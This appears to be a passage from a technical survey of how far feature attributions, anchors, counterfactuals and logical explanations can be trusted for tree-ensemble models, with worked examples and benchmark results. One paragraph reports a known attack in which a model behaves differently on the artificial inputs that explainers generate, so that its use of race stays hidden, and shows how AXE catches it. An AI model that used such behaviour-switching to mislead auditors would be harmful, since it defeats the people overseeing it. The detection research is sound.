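Someone who doesn't know the thresholds learns much less. Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth, and informative if the person knows a limit on the depth. Both results assume continuous features and exact SHAP values.

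The proof of the negative result uses the fact that a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the person. If features are continuous, randomly drawn people almost never share an exact value. A deep enough tree can therefore produce any outputs for the people drawn without changing the person's SHAP values, as long as it keeps its outputs for inputs that share a value with the person and adjusts its output in one further region to restore the average.

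The example model shows that a shallow tree can be enough for this. For a person in cell C with X1 = −0.5 and X2 = 0.5, a second tree can copy the example model in one very thin strip around X1 = −0.5 and another around X2 = 0.5. Everywhere else it outputs a constant of about 1.74, chosen to keep the mean at 1.740. This tree has nine leaves and five levels, and it gives the person the same output and the same two SHAP values as the example model. Yet it outputs about 1.74 for almost everyone, whereas the example model never outputs 1.74.

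A depth limit of five or more does not rule out this tree. The positive result is weaker than it sounds, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even one combination of outputs. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and the proof chooses a sample that reaches all of them, which fixes the tree's average output. The SHAP values give the true average, so they can rule out trees that fit the sample but have a different average.

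Knowing that the model has no interactions does not help either. For a sum of one-feature functions, SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly, but the values are still uninformative if each function can be a tree of any depth. The negative result also holds for explanations of any finite number of people, because each extra person adds only a few more strips, which still contain almost nobody.

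### Anchors and counterfactuals

An *anchor* is a rule that describes a region around the input, such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments". Its *precision* is the share of inputs in the region that get the same decision. If trees can be arbitrarily deep, anchors with a precision below 100% are uninformative. At 95% precision, for example, a deep enough tree can put any finite group of people into the remaining 5%. An anchor with 100% precision is informative at any depth because the decision is certain throughout the region. Two overlapping imperfect anchors might combine into a perfect one, so the negative result extends to several anchors only if they don't overlap.

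A *counterfactual* explanation is another input that gets a different decision, such as the same applicant with a higher income. If it is the closest such input, then every nearer input must get the original decision, which is informative for any tree. A counterfactual without that guarantee reveals the decision at a single point, which is uninformative unless the model is known to be simple. Günther and colleagues note that practical software uses search heuristics, which do not guarantee the closest input. They give an example of a random forest whose decision flips back a tiny distance from the counterfactual, so an applicant who only roughly matched it could be declined again.

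### From one tree to an ensemble

Günther and colleagues prove their results for single trees, but their proofs also allow some inferences about ensembles. Vidal and Schiffer's work on merging forests implies that an ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 600. Because that tree's depth is limited, it formally falls in the informative case, but the proof would then need a sample of about 2^600 (4 × 10^180) inputs.

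Even that conclusion is not strictly valid. Sums of 100 shallow trees are a small subset of all trees of depth 600, and an explanation that is informative about a large class of models can be uninformative about a smaller one. For example, a gradient is informative about linear models in general, but not to someone who already knows the slopes.

The proof for models without interactions gives a more practical number. Suppose there are 30 features and 100 trees of depth 6. Twenty-nine trees with one split each can reproduce the SHAP values of 29 features. The other 71 trees can all split on the remaining feature, using up to 71 × 63 = 4,473 thresholds. Isolating one applicant's value takes two thresholds, so these trees can isolate the applicant being explained and 2,235 others. An ensemble of ordinary size could therefore keep that applicant's prediction and all 30 SHAP values while giving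 arbitrary outputs to the 2,235 others.

A training algorithm is unlikely to produce such a model. Someone who knows how the ensemble was trained and how accurate it is can rule out many strange models before seeing any explanation, but declined applicants rarely know either.

### What the theorems leave open

Günther and colleagues still consider local explanations useful for exploring data and finding errors in code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They are concerned about high-stakes uses, where people expect to rely on the explanation. They also regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, because a proof that an explanation carries some information does not show how to extract it. They propose that providers publish additional information with the explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity or on how fast the explanation changes for nearby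 inputs.

Their standard is also strict, because it counts only what an explanation makes impossible. An anchor with 95% precision is formally uninformative, since the next 20 people in its region could all be exceptions. But if those people are drawn at random, the probability of that is about 10^−26, so the anchor is still good evidence about a random person. Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability reasoning to future work. It would help SHAP values less, since they come with no measure of precision. The two SHAP values above could come from either the example model or the tree that outputs 1.74 for almost everyone.

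### Attributions and the effect of changing a feature

Readers often use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

The theorem covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up as SHAP values do, and *linear*, meaning that in a sum of one-feature functions each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. Suppose a user sees an attribution and has to choose between two possibilities, for example that the output rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. The theorem shows that the user's worst-case success rates under the two possibilities add up to at most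 100%, which flipping a coin also achieves.

The theorem assumes that the possible models include continuous functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks do, so it does not literally cover tree ensembles. The idea behind it works for SHAP with steps too. Suppose income is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the applicant has 50. Two trees with four leaves each give these outputs:

| Income | Share of people | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
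|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 or above 60 | 80% | −0.5625 | −0.4375 |
| 40 to 55 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 55 to 60 | 5% | +1 | −1 |
| Average output | | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| SHAP value at 50 | | +0.40 | +0.40 |

Raising the applicant's income to 57 raises the output by 1 in one tree and lowers it by 1 in the other, but the SHAP value is the same in both trees. This is because the trees also give different outputs for people far from the applicant, and those differences offset the one near the applicant when the SHAP value is computed.

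This is a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test, while LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

One of the two tests was unfair to SHAP because it treated a larger SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That is wrong even for a linear model, where the SHAP value is the slope times the difference between the person's value and the average. If the slope for income is positive, everyone with a below-average income has a negative SHAP value, although a higher income would increase their output. Integrated gradients, a related method that compares the input with a fixed baseline, generally did better in the experiments when the baseline was each feature's minimum. This problem does not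 arise with that baseline, because nobody is below the minimum. The theorem is not affected, because it covers every way of interpreting an attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model to answer it. For a model with ten features whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by over 1%.

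A tree ensemble has no such limit on how fast its output can change, but its thresholds are known. The 100 trees of depth 6 have at most 6,300 thresholds, or an average of at most 210 for each of the 30 features. For a feature with 210 thresholds, running the model once in each of the 211 intervals they create gives the exact effect of any change to that feature alone. Two features together take about 44,500 runs, and each further feature multiplies the number by about 211, so this does not replace an explanation that covers all 30.

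### Why no surrogate is accurate in every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. The methods differ in how they make and weight the copies and in how they measure error.

This leads to a "no free lunch" theorem. If the largest error of the best simple formula for the whole model is D, then any explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood, has an error of at least D in some other neighbourhood.

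In the example model, D is 0.515. The outputs range from 1 to 2.03, so the constant 1.515 is within 0.515 of all of them. No linear formula can do better, because the output jumps by 1.03 where X2 crosses zero and linear formulas are continuous. The constant 2.03 is a perfect surrogate in cell A but is off by 1.03 in cell C.

The theorem does not show that an explanation is bad where the reader needs it, because the second neighbourhood may be far away or contain inputs that never occur. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a study should report its choices, such as the baseline, along with its results.

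Han and colleagues also propose a minimum test for choosing a method. If the model is linear, the method should recover it exactly. This is a reasonable check, but passing it does not show that a method explains a tree ensemble correctly.

### Consistency and sufficiency

The theorems so far concern what an explanation could guarantee. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two quantities that an analyst can estimate from data:

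- *Consistency* is the probability that a random input with the same explanation also has the same prediction.
- *Sufficiency* is the probability that a random input to which the explanation applies has the same prediction, even if its own explanation is different.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example, which declines only cell C, gives three explanations. It tells people in A and B that X2 is below 0, people in D that X1 is above 0, and people in C that X1 is below 0. Everyone with the same explanation gets the same decision, so consistency is 100%. But "X1 is below 0" is also true of everyone in cell A, whom the lender approves, so sufficiency for a declined applicant is 27 ÷ (27 + 33) = 45%. Average sufficiency over all inputs is 85%, which hides that only declined applicants get an explanation with sufficiency below 100%.

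SHAP is perfectly consistent, because adding its values to the model's average output gives the prediction, but this does not guarantee that it divides the total correctly among the features. Dasgupta and colleagues do not assess the sufficiency of SHAP or LIME, because it is unclear when one person's feature scores apply to someone else.

For rules, sufficiency is easy to measure because it is the same as an anchor's precision. In a test on boosted trees trained on census data, a loose anchor for one person covered 7,438 people, 95% of whom had the same prediction as that person. A stricter anchor covered 1,690 people, 98% of whom had the same prediction.

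Estimating these quantities requires the same explanation to occur for more than one case. When decision trees serve as their own explanations, the true scores are 100%, but the estimate for a tree with 2,048 leaves reached 90% only after 4,300 cases. SHAP values are almost never identical for two cases, so the estimator can give them low scores even when they are faithful. On six datasets, it put the consistency of SHAP for boosted trees between 0.00 and 0.03, although the true value is 1. Rounding the values heavily raised the estimate to 0.95 on the census data but left it at 0.00 on a chess dataset, where keeping only the signs raised it to 0.33.

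Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the problem has no general solution. If every explanation is unique, two explanation methods can give identical explanations on any finite sample even though one has perfect scores and the other has scores of 0.5. The scores also depend on who is in the data. When the researchers divided the census data into two populations with different shares of high earners, anchors were the most consistent of four methods in one population and SHAP was in the other.

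### Auditing explanations from outside

A regulator or a customer may have to judge explanations without access to the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who sees only a set of people, the model's decisions about them and the explanations of those decisions. Each explanation consists of a simple local model and the region where it is supposed to hold. The auditor wants to estimate how often the real model differs from the local one within that region by more than a set tolerance.

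The difficulty grows as the regions shrink, because the auditor can test one person's explanation only on other people who fall in that person's region. A region that covers half the population on each of 30 independent features contains about one person in a billion. An auditor with 10,000 explained decisions has about 100 million ordered pairs of people, and expects 0.09 pairs in which the second person falls in the first's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that such an audit is impossible in the high-dimensional settings typical of modern machine learning. Audits matter because a provider can give harmless-looking explanations for a harmful model.

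This limit comes from the auditor's access, and tree ensembles are not especially hard to audit. An auditor who could run the model on 1,000 new inputs drawn from one person's region could estimate the error rate there to within about three percentage points.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her argument starts with the point that an explanation with perfect fidelity would match everything the model computes, so nobody would need the original model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the reader does not know where.

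Defenders of post-hoc explanations answer that these methods let people keep the most accurate model. Rudin disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate on tabular data. This part of the disagreement is empirical, and the answer can differ between datasets.

A logical reply to Rudin's argument is that a statement can be incomplete without being wrong. "If X2 is below 0, the output is 2.03" is true of every input it covers and doesn't apply to the others. Rudin's argument applies to a copy of the whole model and to a linear formula offered without its range, but not to an exact statement about a stated region. The theorems of Günther and colleagues support this reply, since perfect anchors and closest counterfactuals are informative for trees of any depth.

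But for an ensemble, the exact statement may apply to almost nobody. With 210 evenly spread thresholds per feature, the box around one applicant spans about half a percent of the range of each of the 30 features. A useful explanation needs a much larger region, and someone has to verify that the decision is the same throughout it.

Günther and colleagues are closer to Rudin on the general question. They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this. If such a model is small enough, people might as well read it directly. Local explanations are clearly useful for larger ones, such as a tree of depth 10, which is simple in their sense but can have 1,024 leaves. That is too many to read, but the path to each prediction is short.

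## Tests where the right answer is known

The theorems describe how explanations can go wrong. To measure how often they do, researchers set up cases in which they know the correct explanation beforehand. Some use a model so simple that they can read each feature's part in a prediction directly from it. Others invent an outcome that depends on a few chosen features, train a model on it, and check whether the explanations name those features. In both designs, the scores depend on what the researchers count as correct, and few of the tests involve tree ensembles.

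### Reading the answer from a linear model

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds of a class. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, treat each term of that sum as the feature's true contribution:

true score of a feature = its weight × its value

They do something similar for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. A feature's true score is the logarithm of the ratio of how likely the person's value is in one class to how likely it is in the other.

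They trained both kinds of model on 20 tabular datasets and compared three explanation methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, and local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the model's output. For each row, they ranked the features by the size of their scores and calculated the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the true one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

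| Model explained | LIME | KernelSHAP | Local permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The average scores varied widely. For logistic regression on data about forged banknotes, all three methods averaged above 0.77, but on insurance data KernelSHAP averaged −0.30. Scores also varied a lot between rows of the same dataset.

These results look bad for SHAP, but the definition of the right answer accounts for some of them. Suppose a model's log-odds of default fall by 0.05 per year of age and rise by 1 per missed payment. An applicant is 40 and has missed one payment, and the averages are 45 years and 0.2 payments. There are at least three candidates for the correct explanation:

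| Definition of the right answer | Age | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.05 | +1.00 |
| Weight × value | −2.00 | +1.00 |
| Weight × (value − average) | +0.25 | +0.80 |

Interventional SHAP gives the last row. Subtracting 45 from everyone's age would leave every prediction the same, because the model's constant term would change to compensate. But it would change age's true score under the second definition from −2.00 to +0.25.

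The main experiments standardised the numerical features, which makes their averages zero, so the second and third definitions agree for those features. Exact SHAP values should then match the truth almost perfectly, and so should local permutation importance, whose formula gives the same sizes with the opposite sign. On the banknote data, whose four features are all numerical, they scored 0.90 and 0.78, so part of the shortfall must come from how the experiment computed the explanations. The two definitions still disagree on yes-or-no columns. For someone who is not self-employed, weight × value gives the self-employment column zero, but SHAP gives it some credit because other people are self-employed.

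Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also tried other ways of scaling the features, which hardly affected the models' accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for logistic regression.

| Scaling | LIME | KernelSHAP | Local permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average becomes 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Minimum becomes 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Median becomes 0 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

For logistic regression, scaling changed the best method from local permutation to SHAP. For naive Bayes, it moved both methods' scores by less than 0.02. The researchers left open why scaling mattered so much only for logistic regression. A likely reason is that scaling changes the true scores of a logistic regression by moving the zero point, but cancels out of the ratio that defines the true scores for naive Bayes.

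*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a public benchmark with ready-made datasets, models and scores, uses the first definition. For logistic regression, it takes the model's weights as the truth. On home-equity credit data, LIME's rank correlation with the weights was 0.95 and SHAP's was 0.29. A method that multiplies each weight by the feature's value also scored 0.29, so SHAP scored low mainly because it measures each feature's contribution to the prediction rather than its weight. The model's gradient scored a perfect 1.00, since the gradient of a linear function is its weights.

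OpenXAI's benchmarks do not include tree ensembles. For each of eight datasets, Agarwal and colleagues trained one logistic regression and one neural network. Users can add their own models, but the published rankings would be a poor guide to forests because the gradient method, which ranked first, assigns zero to every feature at almost every input when applied to a forest.

This is an extreme case of the general objection that success on a linear model may not carry over to a complicated one. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues accept the objection but defend their test as an early check, because a method that fails on a simple model is unlikely to work on a harder one. That argument is reasonable for LIME, which uses the same procedure on every model. It is weaker for SHAP, because analysts explain forests with TreeSHAP, which doesn't share KernelSHAP's sampling error. A poor KernelSHAP score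 on a logistic regression is therefore weak evidence about TreeSHAP.

Which method does best also depends on how similarity is measured. In the main experiments, local permutation had the best average rank correlation for both kinds of model, but LIME came first on the two other measures, one based on the distance between the lists of scores and one on the angle between them. Suppose the true scores are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. An explanation of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02 is almost exactly right, but its rank correlation is only 0.5 because it swaps the top two features. An explanation of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.04 has a perfect rank correlation, although it almost ignores the second feature. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer ranks because people usually see a short ranked list. Ranks might suit a lender who must name the main reasons for a decision, but not someone who wants to know whether two reasons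 were equally strong.

### Reading the answer from a decision tree

For a single decision tree, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, take the features on the input's path as the right answer. In their example, a tree predicts that a woman has diabetes because her glucose is under 127.5 and she has had more than five pregnancies, so the true features are glucose and pregnancies. They average ten explanations of each prediction to reduce the effect of random sampling, then calculate two scores:

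- *Recall* is the share of the true features that the explanation names. For this score they let the explanation name as many features as the longest path in the tree has, or two-thirds of all the features if that path is too long.
- *Precision* is the share of the named features that are true. Here they count only features whose weights fall in the top quarter of the explanation's weights.

If a model's prediction depends only on glucose and number of pregnancies, an explanation whose longer list includes both has a recall of 100%. If the explanation's two strongest features are glucose and body mass index, its precision is 50%, because only glucose is correct. Velmurugan and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP and could not say that either was better. Fidelity depended on the model, the explanation method and the complexity of the data.

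The features on an input's decision path are a disputable right answer, because trees that compute the same function can have different paths. In the example model, the four-leaf and three-leaf trees compute the same function, but an input in cell A passes through splits on X1 and X2 in the first and only on X2 in the second. Interventional SHAP gives X1 a value of −0.195 for this input in both trees, which counts as correct for the four-leaf tree and as an error for the three-leaf tree.

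The rule also fails for an ensemble. In 100 trees of depth 6, an input goes through up to 600 comparisons, so with 30 features, nearly every feature is likely to appear on some path. Almost any explanation would then have perfect precision, even a random list of features.

### Planting a signal in the data

Planted signals avoid this problem because the researchers choose the right answer before training any model. Liang and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind on forests, comparing LIME and TreeSHAP with their own method, Local MDI+. It adapts MDI+, the corrected form of impurity importance, to single predictions.

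Local MDI+ starts by turning a tree into a regression with one column per split. If L training rows go left at a split and R go right, the column's value is √(R ÷ L) for rows on the left, −√(L ÷ R) for rows on the right, and 0 for rows that never reach the split. An ordinary regression of the outcomes on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. A feature's local score for a row is the sum, over the splits on that feature, of the row's value in the split's column times that column's coefficient.

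Suppose the three-leaf tree is explained for a person in cell C, using 100 training rows whose outcomes equal the model's outputs. The split on X2 sends 34 rows left and 66 right, and the regression coefficient for this split's column is 0.208, so X2 scores −0.718 × 0.208 = −0.149. The split on X1 sends 27 rows left and 39 right, and X1 scores 1.202 × −0.492 = −0.591. These scores equal the Saabas values. Local MDI+ makes the same three changes to the regression as MDI+. It includes the rows that the tree did not train on, adds the feature's original values as an extra column so the regression can fit a smooth trend as well as steps, and penalises large coefficients.

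The forest's score for a feature is the average of its trees' scores for that feature. The regression predicts the real outcomes, not the forest's outputs, so the scores no longer have to add up to the forest's prediction.

To plant known signals, Liang and colleagues took the feature values from 12 real datasets with 15 to 81 features each, which kept the correlations between features realistic. They picked signal features at random and generated new outcomes from them using three formulas: a sum of five features, a sum of three products of two features, and a sum of three features plus 1 for each of three feature pairs whose values were both above zero. They also varied the amount of noise and the number of rows, from 150 to 1,000. They scored each row's explanation by AUC, which here is the probability that it ranks a random signal feature above a random non-signal feature. Local MDI+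 consistently scored higher than LIME and TreeSHAP across the formulas, noise levels and datasets.

This scoring counts the same features as correct for every row, although the third formula makes some of them irrelevant for some people. If the first value in a pair is −2, a small change in the second value cannot trigger the bonus. An explanation that gives the second feature zero importance for that person matches the formula but loses points.

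In a separate test of correlated features, Liang and colleagues generated 250 rows with 100 features. The first 50 were correlated with each other, at levels from 0.5 to 0.99, and the other 50 were independent. Only six features, all from the correlated group, affected the outcome, and noise made up 90% of its variance. When the correlation was strong, LIME and TreeSHAP ranked the independent features above these six. Local MDI+ ranked the six highest at every level of correlation.

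Nobody knows the true features for real outcomes, so the next test retrained the forest. For each training row, Liang and colleagues kept the features that an explanation ranked highest for that row and replaced the rest with their averages. They then trained a new forest on the altered rows and measured its accuracy on unaltered test rows. The table gives each method's average rank over the 12 datasets (1 is best). The uncorrected version is the regression without the three changes.

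| Share of features kept | Local MDI+ | LIME | Uncorrected version | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| 20% | 1.17 | 2.50 | 2.92 | 3.42 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 2.67 | 2.92 | 3.42 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 2.50 | 2.92 | 3.50 |

Ranks do not show the size of a difference, but the paper puts the average improvement in performance at 10%.

To test stability, the researchers trained five forests on the same data with different random seeds. For each row, they counted the distinct features among the top ones in any of the five explanations and divided by the total number of features. With 20 features and a top 10% cutoff, the score runs from 0.1, if all five explanations have the same top two features, to 0.5, if no two explanations share a top feature. Local MDI+ had the lowest scores, and its advantage was larger on datasets with more features.

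Liang and colleagues also added the three changes one at a time and ranked each version against LIME and TreeSHAP. With the top 10% of features, the average rank for stability improved from 2.75 to 2.18 with the extra rows, then to 1.17 with the original feature values, and did not change with the penalty. The original feature values helped most, and they are the same for every forest, so adding them makes the explanations steadier partly by making them depend less on the forest being explained. If five forests really rely on different features, faithful explanations should differ too.

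### When the model used something else

A feature can carry signal in the data without the model using it. The 50 correlated features in that test have a correlation of 0.99, so they are nearly interchangeable, and a forest can split on any of them. Suppose 40% of the forest's splits are on the correlated features and 60% are on the independent features, mostly fitting noise. If the splits are spread evenly within each group, each correlated feature gets 0.8% of them and each independent feature gets 1.2%. An accurate explanation of this forest would rank the independent features higher, as TreeSHAP did, and would therefore do poorly on the test.

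Local MDI+ could do better because it uses the real outcomes. That helps a biologist find the genes behind a disease, but a declined applicant needs to know which features the lender's forest used, including any it should not have used. Liang and colleagues say they want to find the features that generate the data. Their results are good evidence for that purpose, but they do not show that TreeSHAP misdescribes forests.

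Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this difficulty the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. When an explanation disagrees with the planted signal, either the explanation is wrong or the model learned something else, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Reading the answer from a simple model avoids this problem because the answer comes from the model itself. But this approach requires a separate definition of the right answer for every kind of model, and forests don't have an obvious one.

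Agarwal and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity from planted signals. In their example, only features A and B determine the outcome, but C and D are correlated with them. An accurate model could rely on C and D, and a correct explanation of that model would fail the test. Their generator therefore makes features independent within well-separated clusters of rows and randomly chooses which features determine the outcome in each cluster. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the planted explanation.

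Akhavan Rahnama disputes this, using a plot of a neural network trained on data of this type. In one cluster, the planted answer gives no importance to the feature on the horizontal axis, yet the network's nearest class boundary depends on that feature. A feature may be irrelevant inside a cluster, but the model may still need it to tell which cluster a row is in. X2 has a similar role in the example model because it determines whether X1 matters.

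### Taking the answer from the model's behaviour

A third way to define the right answer is to change the input and see what the model does. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, used this definition for images, time series and tables. For tables, each feature can take only evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and its true importance for one row is

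model's output for the row − model's output with that feature lowered by one step

A wrong explanation can't be blamed on the model, because the known answer remains correct even if the model has learned the wrong relationship. Every altered row is also a valid combination of values, so the test doesn't depend on strange inputs that the model never saw in training.

One test used a neural network trained on rows with three features, each varying in steps of 0.01. The outcome was positive if a weighted sum of the features' sines exceeded 0.6. The score measures the overlap between two sets of feature importances, and equals 1 when each feature has the same share of the total in both.

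| Explanation method | Overlap with the true importances |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 |
| LORE, which fits a small decision tree near the input | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT, another gradient-like method for neural networks | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

The winner was nearly certain in advance, because lowering a feature by 0.01 changes a smooth model's output by about 0.01 times the slope, which makes the true importances almost the same as the gradient. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients compared each row with one in which every feature was 0. That is a much larger change, and they may have described it correctly.

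The tests did not include a tree ensemble, for which the definition of true importance would need a different step size. The example input at X1 = −0.5, X2 = −0.1 is far enough from both thresholds that lowering either feature by 0.01 changes nothing. Both true importances would therefore be zero, although raising X2 by 0.2 lowers the output by 1.03. Running the forest in every interval between thresholds would avoid choosing a step, but which change counts as the right answer would still depend on what the person receiving the explanation wants to know.

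### Scoring an explanation without a right answer

AXE avoids the choice by not using a right answer. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ask whether the features that an explanation names are enough to predict the model's output. For each row, AXE works as follows:

- It keeps only the n features that the explanation ranks highest for that row.
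- It finds the k other rows whose values for those features are closest.
- It predicts the model's output for the row from the model's outputs for those neighbours.

The score is the share of rows for which this prediction is right. In one example, the data form four clusters centred on the corners of a square, and the model outputs 1 if X1 is above 0. For an input in the top right cluster, an explanation that names X1 scores about 1.0. One that names X2 scores about 0.5, because the input's neighbours on X2 include both top clusters, which have opposite outputs.

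Rawal and colleagues derive AXE from three requirements. A score should depend on the row being explained, which rules out OpenXAI's use of the same weights for every row. It should depend on the model, which rules out a fixed answer built into the data. It should not depend on the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs, and AXE meets this requirement by using only real rows.

Rawal and colleagues reproduced an attack that hides a model's use of a protected attribute, such as race. The model uses the attribute on real rows but behaves differently on the artificial rows that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanations name a harmless feature instead. The researchers tested ten combinations of dataset and attack, and checked whether each measure scored an explanation that named the protected attribute above one that named a harmless feature. AXE did so every time, with scores of at least 0.955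 for the protected attribute and at most 0.765 for the harmless features. Of two common measures based on altering features, one failed in three of the ten cases and the other in seven.

The researchers built the models themselves, so they knew the correct explanation, and the result is strong evidence that AXE can catch this kind of deception. But the harmless features still scored 0.68 or more, which suggests that a fairly high score can mean little. The rest of the comparison covered logistic regressions and neural networks, not tree ensembles.

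The example model shows why a high score can mislead. Suppose again that the lender declines only cell C, and an explanation names X1 for everyone. X1 has no effect for a person in cell A, but 55% of the people with X1 below 0 are approved, so AXE with five neighbours would correctly predict approval for about 59% of the people in cell A. With many neighbours, it would do so for nearly all of them, and the overall score would approach 73%, the same score as predicting approval for everyone.

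AXE also gives an explanation that names X3 the same score as one that names X2, even though the model never uses X3. X3 is a duplicate of X2, so the nearest rows are the same on both features.

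## Checking explanations by logic over every possible input

AXE scores explanations only on real rows. An explanation in the form of a rule can be tested more strictly, because the rule should hold for every input it covers, including inputs not in the data. Anchors, the best-known method for producing such rules, uses sampling to estimate how often a rule holds. A logic solver can prove that the rule always holds or find an input for which it fails.

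### Anchors and its early tests

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) aims to fix a weakness of LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. LIME's linear formulas do not show which other inputs they apply to. An anchor is a set of conditions, such as "credit score at most 649", that makes this explicit. Besides its precision, each anchor has a *coverage*, the share of all inputs that meet its conditions.

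To estimate precision on tabular data, the method holds the rule's conditions fixed, fills in the other features from a randomly chosen real row, and runs the model. It accepts a rule once the precision is at least 95% with 95% confidence and, among accepted rules, favors those with higher coverage. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. A sampling algorithm spends most of the model runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

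In the example model, if an output of 1.5 or more counts as "high", only cell C is low. For a person in cell C, the empty rule has a precision of 27%, because 27% of inputs are low. Adding "X1 is below 0" raises it to 66%, adding "X2 is above 0" instead raises it to 60%, and adding both raises it to 100%. For a person in cell B, "X1 is above 0" and "X2 is below 0" each have 100% precision, so the method should return the first, which covers 40% of inputs instead of 34%.

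Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested the method on ensembles of 400 boosted trees, among other models. They simulated users who read the explanation of one prediction and then used it to predict the model's output for new rows. One user applied LIME's formula to every row. Another applied it only when the formula's confidence was above a threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold on the test rows to match the precision of Anchors, which no real user could do.

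| Dataset | Precision, Anchors | Precision, LIME on every row | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Reoffending | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

A single rule is precise but covers few people, though a well-chosen set of rules covers more. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which used the method's first version, found that the best two rules covered 65% of inputs for a 400-tree income model and 81% for a 400-tree model of hospital readmission. Rules for borderline cases are much less useful. When one model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, the rule needed nine conditions, including his age band, race and occupation.

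### Sufficient reasons

A *sufficient reason* is a stricter kind of rule. It is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the model's class whatever the other features are, and removing any value from the set would break that guarantee. Logicians also call it an abductive explanation or a prime-implicant explanation. The table lists the sufficient reasons in the example model, along with the *contrastive* explanations, which are the smallest sets of features whose change can flip the class.

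| Cell | Output | Class | Sufficient reasons | Smallest changes that can flip the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.03 | High | X2 | X2 |
| B | 2.03 | High | X1, or X2 | X1 and X2 together |
| C | 1 | Low | X1 and X2 together | X1, or X2 |
| D | 2 | High | X1 | X1 |

Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, someone could change the class without changing any of the values that are supposed to guarantee it. Cell B shows that two correct explanations of one prediction can have no feature in common, so a person who receives only one of them does not learn every set of features that would have been enough.

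A sufficient reason is an anchor with 100% precision over all possible inputs. Günther and colleagues proved that such anchors are informative.

### How a solver checks an ensemble

The solver needs the model as a set of constraints. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, turn each path from root to leaf into an if-then statement. The three-leaf tree of the example model becomes:

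- if X2 < 0, then t = 2.03
- if X2 ≥ 0 and X1 < 0, then t = 1
- if X2 ≥ 0 and X1 ≥ 0, then t = 2

Another constraint sets the ensemble's score equal to the sum of its trees' outputs. To test whether some feature values are sufficient, the analyst fixes those values, leaves the rest free, and requires the model to predict a different class. The values are sufficient if the solver proves that no input satisfies all these constraints. Any input it finds is a counterexample.

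The same test finds a sufficient reason. The procedure starts with all of the row's values, removes them one at a time, and puts a value back only if removing it allows a counterexample. One pass is enough, because a value that was needed while more features were fixed is still needed when fewer are. The result can depend on the order, as in cell B, where the reason is whichever of X1 and X2 is tried second.

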